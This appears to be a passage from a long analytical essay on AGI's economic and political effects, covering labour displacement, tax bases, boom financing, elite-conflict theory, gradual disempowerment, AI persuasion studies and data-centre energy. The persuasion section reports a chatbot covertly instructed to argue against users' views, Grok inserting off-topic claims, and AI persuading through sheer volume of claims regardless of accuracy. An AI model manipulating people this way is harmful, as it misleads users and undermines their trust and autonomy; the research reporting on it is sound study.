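From 1987 to 2017, the displacement of labour by automation rose to 0.70% a year, while its reinstatement through new tasks fell to 0.35%. Growth in total pay per head of population slowed from 2.5% a year to 1.33%, though mostly because productivity grew more slowly. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer displacement from falls in an industry's labour share that the prices of labour and capital don't explain, so they could mistake a fall with another cause, such as employers gaining more power over pay, for automation.

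### If AI can also do the new tasks

New tasks have protected workers because machines could not do them. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, doubt that this would continue under AGI. They break jobs into basic tasks much smaller than those in a job description. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI, decides what result is wanted, writes a request, reads the answer and judges whether to try again. People did these things long before the job existed. If new jobs only recombine old basic tasks, an AI that could do every basic task could do any new job from the day it appeared.

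In their model, wages depend on how hard the hardest human tasks are. If enough tasks always remain beyond machines, wages can rise forever. If human abilities have an upper limit and AI passes it, wages collapse. They can also collapse earlier, because displaced workers crowd into the few tasks that remain. Investment pushes wages up, since workers in those tasks become more valuable as machines multiply. In one simulation, AI automates a large batch of work quickly and the rest slowly, and wages collapse, then recover as investment catches up.

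*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes a scenario in which AI can do everything within 20 years. In this scenario, economic growth settles at 18% a year and the labour share of income falls dramatically.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) finds that average wages end up higher with AGI than before it. Running a computer still costs money, so a person who does useful work saves computing power and can earn what that power is worth. But wages stop rising with output, and labour's share of income approaches zero as computing power grows.

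By his own figures, this could take a long time. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then have 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of all computers, and computers would need 16 to 23 years to catch up if their capacity doubled every year. It would take less time if AI needed less computing than a brain to do the same work. Even if the average wage rose in the long run, many people could earn less for decades.

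### Who buys the output and who pays the taxes

A falling labour share can also reduce demand, because people who live on wages usually spend more of their income than people who live on profits. Suppose workers spend 90% of each extra dollar and owners spend 40%. If $10 billion moves from pay to profits, consumer spending falls by $5 billion. Unless investment, exports or government spending fills the gap, firms will be unable to sell everything they can make. Data centre construction can fill it, but only while the construction continues.

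Government revenue can also fall while output grows, as it does in the second row of the table, if income shifts from labour to capital. Most countries in the OECD, a group of mainly rich economies, tax labour income much more heavily than capital income, according to Ieong, Saputra and colleagues in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*. In the United States, about three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026, *The future of tax policy*).

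*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, calculates how far the labour share would have to fall to reduce tax revenue. The share was 57% in 2023. It would have to drop to about 52% in a single year to push revenue below its starting level, and to about 21% within ten years to keep it there. Over the past 73 years, the labour share has fallen by an average of 0.1% a year.

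ITIF's model is a good reply to anyone who expects ordinary automation to bankrupt the state, but its test is easy to pass. Revenue in the model grows by about 4% a year when labour's share of income is steady. That is roughly twice the usual growth of the American economy after inflation, so the figures must include inflation. A government could therefore pass the test and still be able to buy less each year, while an ageing population needed more. ITIF also assumes that displaced workers will find new occupations as they have before, which Korinek and Suh question.

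With full AGI, tax revenue might rise sharply but still shrink relative to the economy. In the last row of the table, it nearly doubles but falls from 19% to 11.5% of output. Whether this revenue is enough depends on how many people need support because they can no longer earn a living.

### Jobs and adoption in 2026

AI has not yet visibly reduced total employment. Georgieva wrote in October 2026 that there was "no apparent impact on the job market". She also cited IMF research on Asia and the Pacific, where employers' demand for workers had fallen by about 10% in occupations in which AI could do or change much of the work. Demand for people who can use AI was growing.

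These findings are compatible. If highly exposed occupations made up a fifth of all jobs, a 10% fall in demand for them would lower total demand by 2%, and growth elsewhere could hide it. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* similarly reports that after ChatGPT's release, postings for the most exposed jobs fell relative to trend, mainly where AI is more likely to replace people than to help them.

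The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The figures come from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say employers are failing to hire people rather than laying them off.

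AI may account for only part of the gap. The researchers also point to higher interest rates and excess hiring during the pandemic. The timing suggests other causes too, since April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, was too soon for AI to have replaced many office workers. The researchers' figures on entry-level jobs are better evidence of AI's effect. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed across the broader economy. If AI does the routine work on which beginners used to learn, firms may later run short of experienced staff.

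Lower demand for labour can also reduce pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using records of how people used Anthropic's AI. They estimate a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The effect was largest for the lowest earners and not significant for top earners. The large effect on service workers is surprising because AI is strongest at software and office work, and something else may have slowed their wage growth at the same time.

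Adoption data also show little sign of mass replacement of workers. In February 2026, the trading firm Citadel Securities used survey data analysed by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis to point out that daily use of generative AI for work was "unexpectedly stable" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*).

The number of people who use AI each day doesn't measure how much of their work it does, and the figures predate later models such as GPT-6 Astra. Still, steady use is more consistent with slower hiring in a few occupations than with a sudden collapse in office work. It also leaves unclear who will pay for all the data centres.

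### How the boom is financed

The largest builders of data centres, known as hyperscalers, include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. For years they could pay for most of their investment from profits, but now they also borrow heavily. According to Georgieva, their share of newly issued investment-grade bonds, the debt of companies that rating agencies consider reliable, rose from less than 1% to 10% in two years. Their share of all outstanding bonds is likely to be smaller.

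AI companies also finance one another. A hyperscaler invests in an AI developer, which uses the money to rent computers from the same hyperscaler. If the hyperscaler invests $10 billion and the developer spends $8 billion of it on computing, the hyperscaler reports $8 billion in sales and owns a stake in a fast-growing company, yet no outside customer has paid anything. Such deals can make sense, just as it can make sense for a manufacturer to lend a customer the money to buy its machines. But they make demand look stronger than it is and make the companies financially dependent on one another.

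If customers then paid less for AI than investors expected, the developer would struggle to raise more money and would rent fewer computers. The hyperscaler would lose sales, and its stake in the developer would lose value. It would order fewer chips, so the chipmaker's profits would fall. Share prices would drop across the industry, and pension funds and insurers that held the shares and bonds would take losses. Households whose savings had shrunk would spend less, and builders would stop work on half-finished data centres. Georgieva warns that investors in many countries hold AI assets, so the losses could spread around the world. A serious cyberattack or an incident with an advanced model could also set off the fall in share prices.

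In the Cascade group's terms, debt and circular deals are the stress, and disappointing revenue is the trigger. How far the damage spreads depends on the lenders. The hyperscalers have large profits from other businesses and could probably keep paying their debts through a bad year or two. Smaller companies that borrowed against a single customer's promise to rent their computers would be in much more danger.

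### Railways and the dot-com boom

A technology can succeed while its investors lose money. During Britain's railway mania in the 1840s, railway shares soared until 1845 and then lost about two thirds of their value by 1850. Over roughly the same years, the network grew from a little over 2,000 miles to more than 6,000, and passengers and factories used the lines for generations.

Something similar happened with the internet. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and did not pass its old peak until 2015. WorldCom and Global Crossing, which had laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed, went bankrupt. Other companies later used the cheap fibre capacity to deliver video and other services.

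These booms did different amounts of damage to the wider economy. After the dot-com crash, shareholders bore much of the loss, and the American recession of 2001 was short and mild. In 1873, the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after it could not sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific railway. Other banks failed, the New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days, and a long depression followed. The hyperscalers' move from spending profits to selling bonds matters because losses are more dangerous when they fall on banks and other lenders who themselves owe money.

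The AI boom may also leave less of lasting use than earlier investment in railways and optical fibre, because track and fibre last for decades, whereas an AI chip can be outdated in about five years. Data centre buildings and power connections would remain useful, but a company that bought them cheaply after a crash might still have to replace the most expensive equipment inside.

### When AI earns too little, and when it replaces too many

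AI could cause a financial crash if it earned less than it cost. Profits at AI companies would fall first, and builders, chipmakers and programmers would lose their jobs. AI could also cause a crisis if it worked so well that it replaced people faster than they could find other work. Productivity and profits would then rise as employers cut their payrolls, and households would suffer the first losses.

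Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* imagines an economic crisis in which AI displaces workers. The investment research firm wrote it in February 2026 as a memo from June 2028, and called it "a scenario, not a prediction". In Lichtenberg's summary, companies replace office workers with AI agents and spend the savings on more AI, which lets them replace more workers. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the main American share index falls by 38%. Well-paid people who had been safe borrowers can no longer pay their mortgages. Software companies default on their debts because customers use AI to write their own programs. Citrini uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that enriches the owners of computers but never reaches ordinary consumers. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the essay had partly caused that week's fall in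 share prices.

Frank Flight of Citadel Securities replied that owners spend the profits, invest them or pay tax on them, and that lower prices let everyone buy more. He also noted that job advertisements for software engineers had risen by 11% in a year. He added that if companies tried to replace workers very quickly, they would bid up the price of computing until people were cheaper again for some tasks.

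Flight is right that income does not vanish when it moves from workers to owners, but how the owners use it matters. Owners who invest their profits in more data centres keep total spending up, but this does little for a former accountant with a mortgage, and the new computers may replace someone else. The price of computing does slow the replacement of workers, but only weakly in the long run, because workers can't charge more than it would cost to do the same job by computer, and better AI needs less computing. Rising demand for programmers in early 2026 counts against the idea that a collapse had already begun, but it is poor evidence about 2028. Other critics of Citrini accepted that wages could stagnate for decades while output grew, as happened in early industrial Britain.

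Citrini's spiral would happen only if companies replaced people faster than other employers hired them, each round of job losses caused another nearly as large, and governments and central banks did too little, all at the same time. The employment figures for 2026 are far from this, though an AGI that could do most office work would make the first condition much easier to meet.

A jobs crisis and a financial crisis could also happen together. If several companies sold equally capable AI, competition might push its price so low that none of them could repay their debts, while employers used the cheap AI to cut staff. Workers and investors would both lose, but customers would gain.

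### What policy could do

Georgieva recommends guarding against a crash with rules that already exist for banks. Capital requirements make a bank fund part of its lending with its owners' money, so that the owners absorb losses first. Concentration limits stop a bank from lending too much to one borrower or industry. To work, these rules would have to account for the links between AI companies, since repayment of loans to a developer, its landlord and its chip supplier may all depend on the same customers. Regulators would also need data on lending by private funds, which appears only partly in banks' accounts.

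Those rules would do little for people whose jobs disappear. The usual answer is retraining, and *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US has begun with more than $500 million for it. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey study (Ramírez, Ellingrud et al., 2026), estimates that about 11 million American workers may have to change occupation over the next decade. Only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. Divided among the 11 million, $500 million is about $45 each. Retraining would therefore need far more money and easier entry to licensed occupations. It would also have to lead to jobs that AI could not soon do equally well.

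Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants governments to aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments to people who have lost their jobs. He proposes using revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. His plan depends on governments being able to collect that revenue. There is demand for such work, and people may choose to keep some of it human. Korinek and Suh find that wages could keep growing even after full automation became possible if society reserved enough "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, for people.

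Korinek and Lockwood would raise a larger share of tax revenue from consumption. A tax on chatbot subscriptions, for instance, would raise money without discouraging factories from using AI. They oppose taxes on robots or computing hardware for now because these would discourage investment. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) also opposes taxing the use of AI. A consumption tax would need a reliable way to separate household use from business use, and it would need cooperation between countries because AI services cross borders. It would also leave people who had lost their wages worse off unless the government returned enough of the money to them.

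Even consumption taxes might fail with full AGI. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood consider AI systems that run companies and reinvest nearly everything they earn, so little of it becomes wages or household spending. Governments would then have to tax the growth of the AI systems' resources. A heavy tax today would leave less to tax later, just as a large catch leaves fewer fish.

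Korinek and Lockwood also suggest public funds that own shares in AI companies, so that the public's income rises with AI profits. Such a fund would work well if AI replaced many workers, because it would grow as wages fell. But in a crash, a government that had bought shares near the top of the boom would lose money just as tax revenue fell and unemployment rose.

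## Inequality, elite conflict and concentrated power

If AGI moved income from workers to the owners of machines, it could change who holds political power as well as who is rich. Some scholars of past revolutions would expect unrest, led by educated people who had lost their prospects. Other writers fear that unrest would no longer work, because rulers with capable machines would not need everyone else's cooperation. Both could happen in the same country, with unrest coming first and later losing its effect.

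### A formula for political stress

Structural-demographic theory tries to measure how close a society is to revolt. The sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed it after studying the English Civil War and other early modern uprisings, and the former ecologist Peter Turchin developed it with several colleagues. They divide a society into ordinary people, elites and the state. Like the Cascade group, they distinguish slow, measurable pressures from triggers, which are nearly impossible to predict.

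Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, multiply three pressures to get a Political Stress Indicator:

political stress = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

| Term | Formula | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mobilisation potential | (1/w) × share of people in cities × share aged 20 to 29 | Hardship among people who can easily gather and protest |
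| Elite mobilisation potential | (1/ε) × (e/s) | Competition among elites for money and government posts |
| State fiscal distress | (national debt/GDP) × share of people who distrust the government | A state short of both money and support |

Here w is the typical wage divided by GDP per person, and ε is average elite income divided by GDP per person. Elites make up a share e of the population, and government employees a share s.

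Because the three terms multiply, moderate increases in each produce a large increase in total stress. If all three rise by 50%, stress rises to about 3.4 times its old level (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). An improvement in one term can also offset increases in the others. If hardship and elite competition both rose by 50%, a 56% fall in fiscal distress would leave total stress roughly unchanged.

The theory also attributes surplus elites to wages that lag behind output, because more of the economy's income then goes to people at the top and more people join them. In the model, the elite share of the population, e, grows at the rate μ₀(w₀ − w)/w, where w is the relative wage, w₀ is the relative wage at which the share stays constant, and μ₀ sets the speed. Elite income is ε = (1 − λw)/e, where λ is the share of the population in the labour force, so a larger elite divides the same surplus among more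 people. Doubling the number of elites therefore quadruples elite mobilisation potential, since twice as many people compete for posts and each has half the income.

### What AGI would do to the index

This index measures hardship by w, wages relative to GDP per person. If GDP per person doubles and wages stay the same, w halves and mass mobilisation potential doubles, although nobody has become poorer. Restrepo's model of AGI, in which average wages rise but labour's share of income approaches zero, would push mass mobilisation potential towards infinity. Applying the theory to an age of abundance requires assuming that people rebel because they fall behind, even when they live better than before.

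In the earlier example of an economy in which AI does 90 of 100 tasks, stress falls by about 11% if everything else stays constant. Output triples and the labour share falls from 60% to 10%, so the relative wage falls to a sixth of its old level and mass mobilisation potential rises sixfold. But if government debt stays the same, it is only a third as large relative to output. Elites also divide 90% of income instead of 40%, which lowers elite mobilisation potential by 56%. If the elite then grew by half, stress would rise to twice its original level.

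The initial fall depends on the model's assumption that everything workers don't receive is divided among all the elites. Under AGI, the owners of chips and AI models might instead take nearly all of it, while lawyers and managers lose their salaries. Elite competition would then rise at once, even if the number of elites didn't grow.

Turchin expects this kind of loss, and *When A.I. Comes for the Elites* compares it with earlier ones. Between 1900 and 1960, engines reduced the number of horses in the United States from 21 million to 3 million, but politics hardly changed because horses have no social power. Men without degrees did better than horses but lost ground from the 1970s, and without leaders or organisation they could do little except vote for populists. Graduates have the skills and connections to organise, and Turchin argues that an excess of highly educated young people was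 the main force behind revolutions from 1848 to the Arab Spring of 2011.

Turchin argues that people who miss out on elite positions can become "counter-elites", who turn popular discontent against the government. He worries most about lawyers, because lawyers such as Robespierre, Lenin and Castro have led many revolutions. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. Starting salaries for new law graduates are already split, with about a quarter of those reported around $190,000, about half around $60,000 and almost none in between. Many graduates owe $160,000 or more. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work.

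AI could quickly increase the number of qualified people who miss out on elite positions. If 120 people compete for 100 positions, 20 miss out. If AI removes 20 of those positions, 40 miss out, so a 20% fall in positions doubles the number of disappointed people. Automating 44% of legal work could eliminate a smaller share of lawyers' jobs, however, because cheaper legal services could bring in clients who now go without. Small Wars Journal (2025), which applies Turchin's theory to AGI, adds that workers hurt by earlier automation may feel some satisfaction when professionals lose their jobs too. Professionals might then find it harder to recruit a mass following.

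Turchin expects a "huge destabilizing shock" over about a decade, followed by adjustment. He says one pressure is easing because the number of young adults in the United States peaked in the late 2010s, although he considers age structure less important than other causes of instability. He thinks reform could work, as it did in the Progressive and New Deal eras, but has no confidence that America's divided political system will manage it.

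### How well the theory has done

In 2010, Turchin predicted in *Nature* that the next decade would probably bring growing instability to the United States and western Europe. His forecast went against the trend, since violent unrest in major Western countries had been declining for 25 to 40 years. Turchin and Korotayev later checked it against an international database of protests and riots that ran to 2018. After 2010, the yearly number of both rose about tenfold in the United States, and Britain followed a similar pattern. France, Italy and Spain also became less stable. Turchin and Korotayev finished the analysis in January 2020, before the pandemic and the protests over the killing of George Floyd.

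The forecast got the direction right when many people expected the opposite, but this is weaker evidence that it identified the causes. The database counts any peaceful gathering of at least 100 people against the government, and in the United States after 2010 such demonstrations were five times as common as riots. A rise in peaceful protest can be a sign of a healthy democracy. The similar timing in five countries could also come from shared shocks, such as the 2008 financial crisis and the spread of smartphones. Turchin and Korotayev had full models for only the United States and Britain.

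Turchin also believes in a separate 50-year cycle of violence, with American peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970. Extending that cycle would have given another peak around 2020 without any data on wages or elites. The peak due in 1820 never came, which he and Korotayev attribute to favourable social conditions. The cycle is hard to disprove if such conditions can explain a missing peak.

The choice of historical cases is another weakness. Turchin and Korotayev list about twenty crises that researchers have studied in detail, from the late Roman Republic to the Arab Spring. They concede that the first tests were partly circular, because Goldstone had used some of the same data to build the theory, but say that most later tests used new data. Daniel Hoyer, Turchin and colleagues have since compiled a database of 168 crises. They found that the consequences, such as civil war or population decline,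 varied so much that there was no typical crisis. This is hard to reconcile with Turchin's remark that a society with too many frustrated elites usually ends in revolution or civil war. A collection of crises also cannot show how often societies under similar stress avoided one.

In *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk points out that Turchin sometimes defines elites by income and sometimes by rare positions such as elected office. He quotes Francis Fukuyama's complaint that the category can mean the top 1%, the top 10% or anyone with a professional job and a degree. A researcher who can choose among these groups will find too many elites in almost any period. Mounk also objects that Turchin's periods of American turmoil, from the 1850s to the 1910s and from the 1970s to today, are so long that they include many quiet years.

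Mounk accepts the older idea behind the theory. In 1960, South Korean law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb, and many found no suitable work. He denies that anything similar has happened in America, where graduates are still well paid and a historian who can't find an academic job can become an advertising executive. Most of the voters behind the recent upheaval in American politics were working-class rather than frustrated academics. Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026) partly supports him. Unemployment among recent graduates is now above the overall rate, but it is only a little over 5%.

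This is a good reply to Turchin's account of the 2010s, but it would be much weaker under AGI. Mounk's disappointed graduates are harmless because they can find decent work elsewhere. If AI could also do the advertising executive's job, the United States would look more like South Korea in 1960, though with far more money to support the people who lost out.

### Rulers who no longer need the ruled

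Turchin's argument depends on graduates having power that horses lack, and AGI could take that power away. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), by the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho, describes a worst case in which the rich and powerful stop needing other people. Carvalho calls this a "tail risk", an unlikely but extreme outcome.

He first explains why European elites gave up some of their wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Strikes and riots threatened their safety and stopped their factories, so they conceded votes and welfare to prevent revolution. They also gained from public schools and hospitals, because industry needed skilled and healthy workers. AGI and capable robots would remove both reasons. Strikes would cost employers nothing if machines could do the strikers' work, and a country's military strength would no longer depend on how many citizens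 were willing to fight.

Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars, pays taxes on the profits and wages, and spends money on food and servants. With advanced AI, it could convert the factory to make robots that farm its land and run its house. The family would then buy and sell very little, so the government would have few transactions to tax. The family would also have no material interest in anyone else's health or education, whereas even medieval lords needed peasants to grow their food, and stewards, clerks and blacksmiths to run their estates. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would depend on the goodwill of people who gained nothing from paying it.

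Cheap AI would limit the power of a few giant companies, as Carvalho acknowledges, but this danger would remain because anyone with enough robots would still need fewer workers.

Turchin's structural-demographic theory suggests a reason to doubt Carvalho's account, in which elites act together against everyone else. In Turchin's theory, elites fight one another, and the losers look for allies among the public. As long as elections decide who governs, a rich faction that wants to beat its rivals has a reason to offer voters something. Democracy would be in more danger if one faction won completely, or if machines could keep a government in office after it lost an election.

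Oil states offer a partial test because their governments get their income from oil rather than from citizens' work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as warnings and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on public jobs and subsidies. These monarchies show that rulers who don't depend on taxpayers may still spend money to keep citizens content, while giving them little say in government. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. This supports the paper's advice to introduce taxes on AI use early, while governments still depend on their citizens.

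AI already helps some governments keep order. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases reduced unrest.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe freedom as a "narrow corridor" between a state too weak to keep order and a state too strong for anyone to restrain. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), which Seb Krier of Google DeepMind co-wrote, argues that AGI could push countries out of the corridor on either side. One Percent Rule's *Will AGI destabilize liberal institutions?* explains that East Germany's secret police had too few officers to watch every citizen at once, a limit that AGI would remove. It adds that a government might instead lose the power to protect anyone if companies and criminal groups gained abilities that only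 states once had.

The corridor explains why a stronger state isn't always an improvement. Better surveillance might prevent riots and improve tax collection, reducing the stress that Turchin measures. But unless courts, journalists and voters also became more able to check the government, the country would move from disorder towards tyranny. Krier and his co-authors want governments to use AI under human oversight, protect privacy by technical as well as legal means, and let people appeal any machine decision to a human.

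### Gradual disempowerment

In Carvalho's account, a small group of people remains in charge. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that even the people at the top could lose control, without any AI planning to seize it. Their argument is close to Bales's account of how competition could push people to hand over more and more decisions to AI.

Their argument rests on the idea that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to function. In the economy, AI would first replace workers and later the managers who decide what to produce. In culture, AI would make a growing share of what people read and watch. Past societies died out, along with their ideas, when those ideas made it impossible to feed themselves or raise children. If machines did the work, harmful ideas could spread without that check. In politics, a state that lived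 on taxes from AI and used AI to run its offices and police would have less reason to listen to citizens.

Losses in one area could speed up losses in another. Citizens who earned little would have less influence over politics, and governments might then do less to protect their incomes. Kulveit and his co-authors think the result could be permanent and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees that the danger is serious and knows of no good solution either.

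A reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts much of this for ordinary people but not for everyone. It argues that people who own companies and land would still receive income after wages had disappeared, and could have AI invest it for them. If AI systems somehow earned money, governments could tax it. People would still have the money, so they would decide which films and books succeeded, whether people or AI made them. The leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control and would be few enough to reach an agreement. If their AI was honest, it would also warn them in time.

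The reply therefore guesses that extreme concentration of power among humans and a catastrophe caused by AI with harmful goals are each about ten times as likely as everyone losing control despite well-behaved AI. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is always bad, since people can be selfish and incompetent, and trustworthy AI might serve them better than they serve themselves.

The point about ownership is strong, but owning something doesn't guarantee control over it. Suppose a pension fund run by AI owns shares in companies run by AI. The pensioners receive the dividends, but no human may understand what the companies do or be able to change it. Most AI would also work for companies and governments rather than for individuals, and those institutions already serve people imperfectly. The reply itself describes a world in which this goes wrong, where about twenty AI companies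 compete for customers, people prefer systems that flatter them, and those who want honest advice become a shrinking minority.

Concentrated power is a more likely danger than everyone losing control of AGI. It requires only that powerful people keep acting in their own interest, whereas everyone would lose control only if even the best-informed and most powerful people in the world failed to protect themselves.

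Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that both Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios show society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. In their feedback loops, each harm makes the next one worse. Real societies also have loops that slow a process down, as when job losses create a protest movement that wins new laws. He adds that people act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. A sound bank can fail because its customers think it will. Similarly, the expectation of AGI could cause major conflict before AGI exists. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

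Jedlička is right that a forecast is incomplete if it leaves out resistance, but resistance can fail, and Carvalho's argument helps explain when it might. Workers can win concessions by striking while employers need them, and soldiers can refuse orders while governments need them. If AGI makes both replaceable, the same actions would achieve much less ten years later.

### How far AI can change people's minds

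A government or company that could persuade people would have less need to force them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI persuades better than skilled humans. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI or a human who tried to change their view. The human experts could earn bonuses of up to £1,000, and the debaters among them had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

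| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The AI won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with the coached debaters. Persuasion depended more on the number of factual claims than on the number of accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when claims were wrong.

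In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Among participants recontacted five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants had also agreed to a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, which few voters would choose to have with a campaign's chatbot.

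Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT, which 3,160 people used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used a normal version, and some of that group had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

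Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 1-point result was not statistically significant, although a broader three-question measure showed a very small effect. Covert persuasion failed mostly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the secretly persuasive version had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics for everyone, but 40% still never encountered the subject.

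This finding is reassuring about one kind of manipulation, because a company that wants a large effect has to make its chatbot argue openly. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, inserted claims about South Africa into conversations about baseball, and people noticed. Regulators can notice such behavior too. But a shift of one point, if real, could still decide a close election, and a company could use the same method on many subjects at once. The experiment tested only one assistant, in the United States, where people can hear other opinions. Velez and colleagues could not show what would happen if a government controlled the news, the schools and every available chatbot for years.

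Hackenburg and colleagues see two ways powerful persuaders could gain from AI. Rich campaigns could buy the best systems, or the companies that make the systems could decide which positions the systems are used to promote. But if good systems became cheap, a small charity could compete with a much larger one, and voters could learn more from a conversation than from an advertisement. The benefit to voters would depend on the accuracy of the systems' claims, which varied widely between the models in the study.

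### Could AI make government work better?

The same abilities could help governments do their jobs and help citizens restrain them. An AI that found tax fraud could reduce public debt, and one that decided benefits claims correctly on the first day could increase trust in government. Both changes would lower the state fiscal distress in Turchin's index. One Percent Rule describes further proposals, such as simulating a law's effects before parliament passes it, and holding citizens' assemblies in which AI summarises what people think and suggests options. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* proposes giving every citizen an AI that represents their political interests, so that officials could no longer rely on the public being too busy to pay attention.

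Trials of AI in government have produced modest results. In late 2024, the British government gave Microsoft's AI assistant to 20,000 civil servants, who estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day, or about 5% of an eight-hour day. But a separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no solid evidence that the time saved made staff more productive. Faster email drafting may not improve the state's capacity to carry out decisions, because an official may still wait months for another department's approval.

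The evidence on public discussion is more encouraging. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, thirteen times the effect of their own covert campaign. These conversations were designed to change people's minds, so the same method could promote a false belief.

Google DeepMind tested a different use of AI in a study published in *Science* in 2024. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on divisive questions, and an AI drafted a statement that the whole group might accept, then revised it in response to members' criticisms. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. No government had promised to act on what the groups agreed.

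## Energy, climate and the ecological crisis

AI affects energy use and emissions in three ways. Data centres use electricity. AI also changes how much energy other activities use, for example by helping a factory waste less heat or making car travel easier. And if AI speeds up economic growth, people will buy more goods, homes and flights, which all require energy.

In April 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published estimates of all three in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The 0.8% in the table is converted from the agency's data-centre figure, which covers ordinary computing as well as AI.

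| Effect | IEA estimate | Approximate change in world energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for data centres | 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030 | +0.8% |
| Savings in other sectors | 13 exajoules by 2035, if users overcome the barriers to adoption | −3% |
| Energy for faster economic growth | 1% to 4% more demand in 2035 | +1% to +4% |

The sum of these figures ranges from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 2%. Data centres are the smallest item, although they attract most of the public debate. The growth estimate assumes that AI raises productivity moderately, so it is of little use for judging the effects of AGI.

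Small changes still matter because the climate has little room for error. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, suggests that carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025, but the world is still heading for at least 2.4C of warming this century (Evans, 2026, *‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification*). Warming could return to 1.5C by 2100, but only after decades above that level.

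### Data centres and the grid

Data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) reports that the November outlook projects about 1,000 TWh by 2030. That is almost 16% growth a year. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the IEA expects total electricity use to rise from 28,200 to 33,600 TWh over the same period. Data centres' share would therefore grow from 1.7% to 3%, and they would account for just under a tenth of the total increase. Other causes include factories, electric vehicles and air conditioning. If both growth rates continued after 2030, data centres would use about 9% of the world's electricity by 2040.

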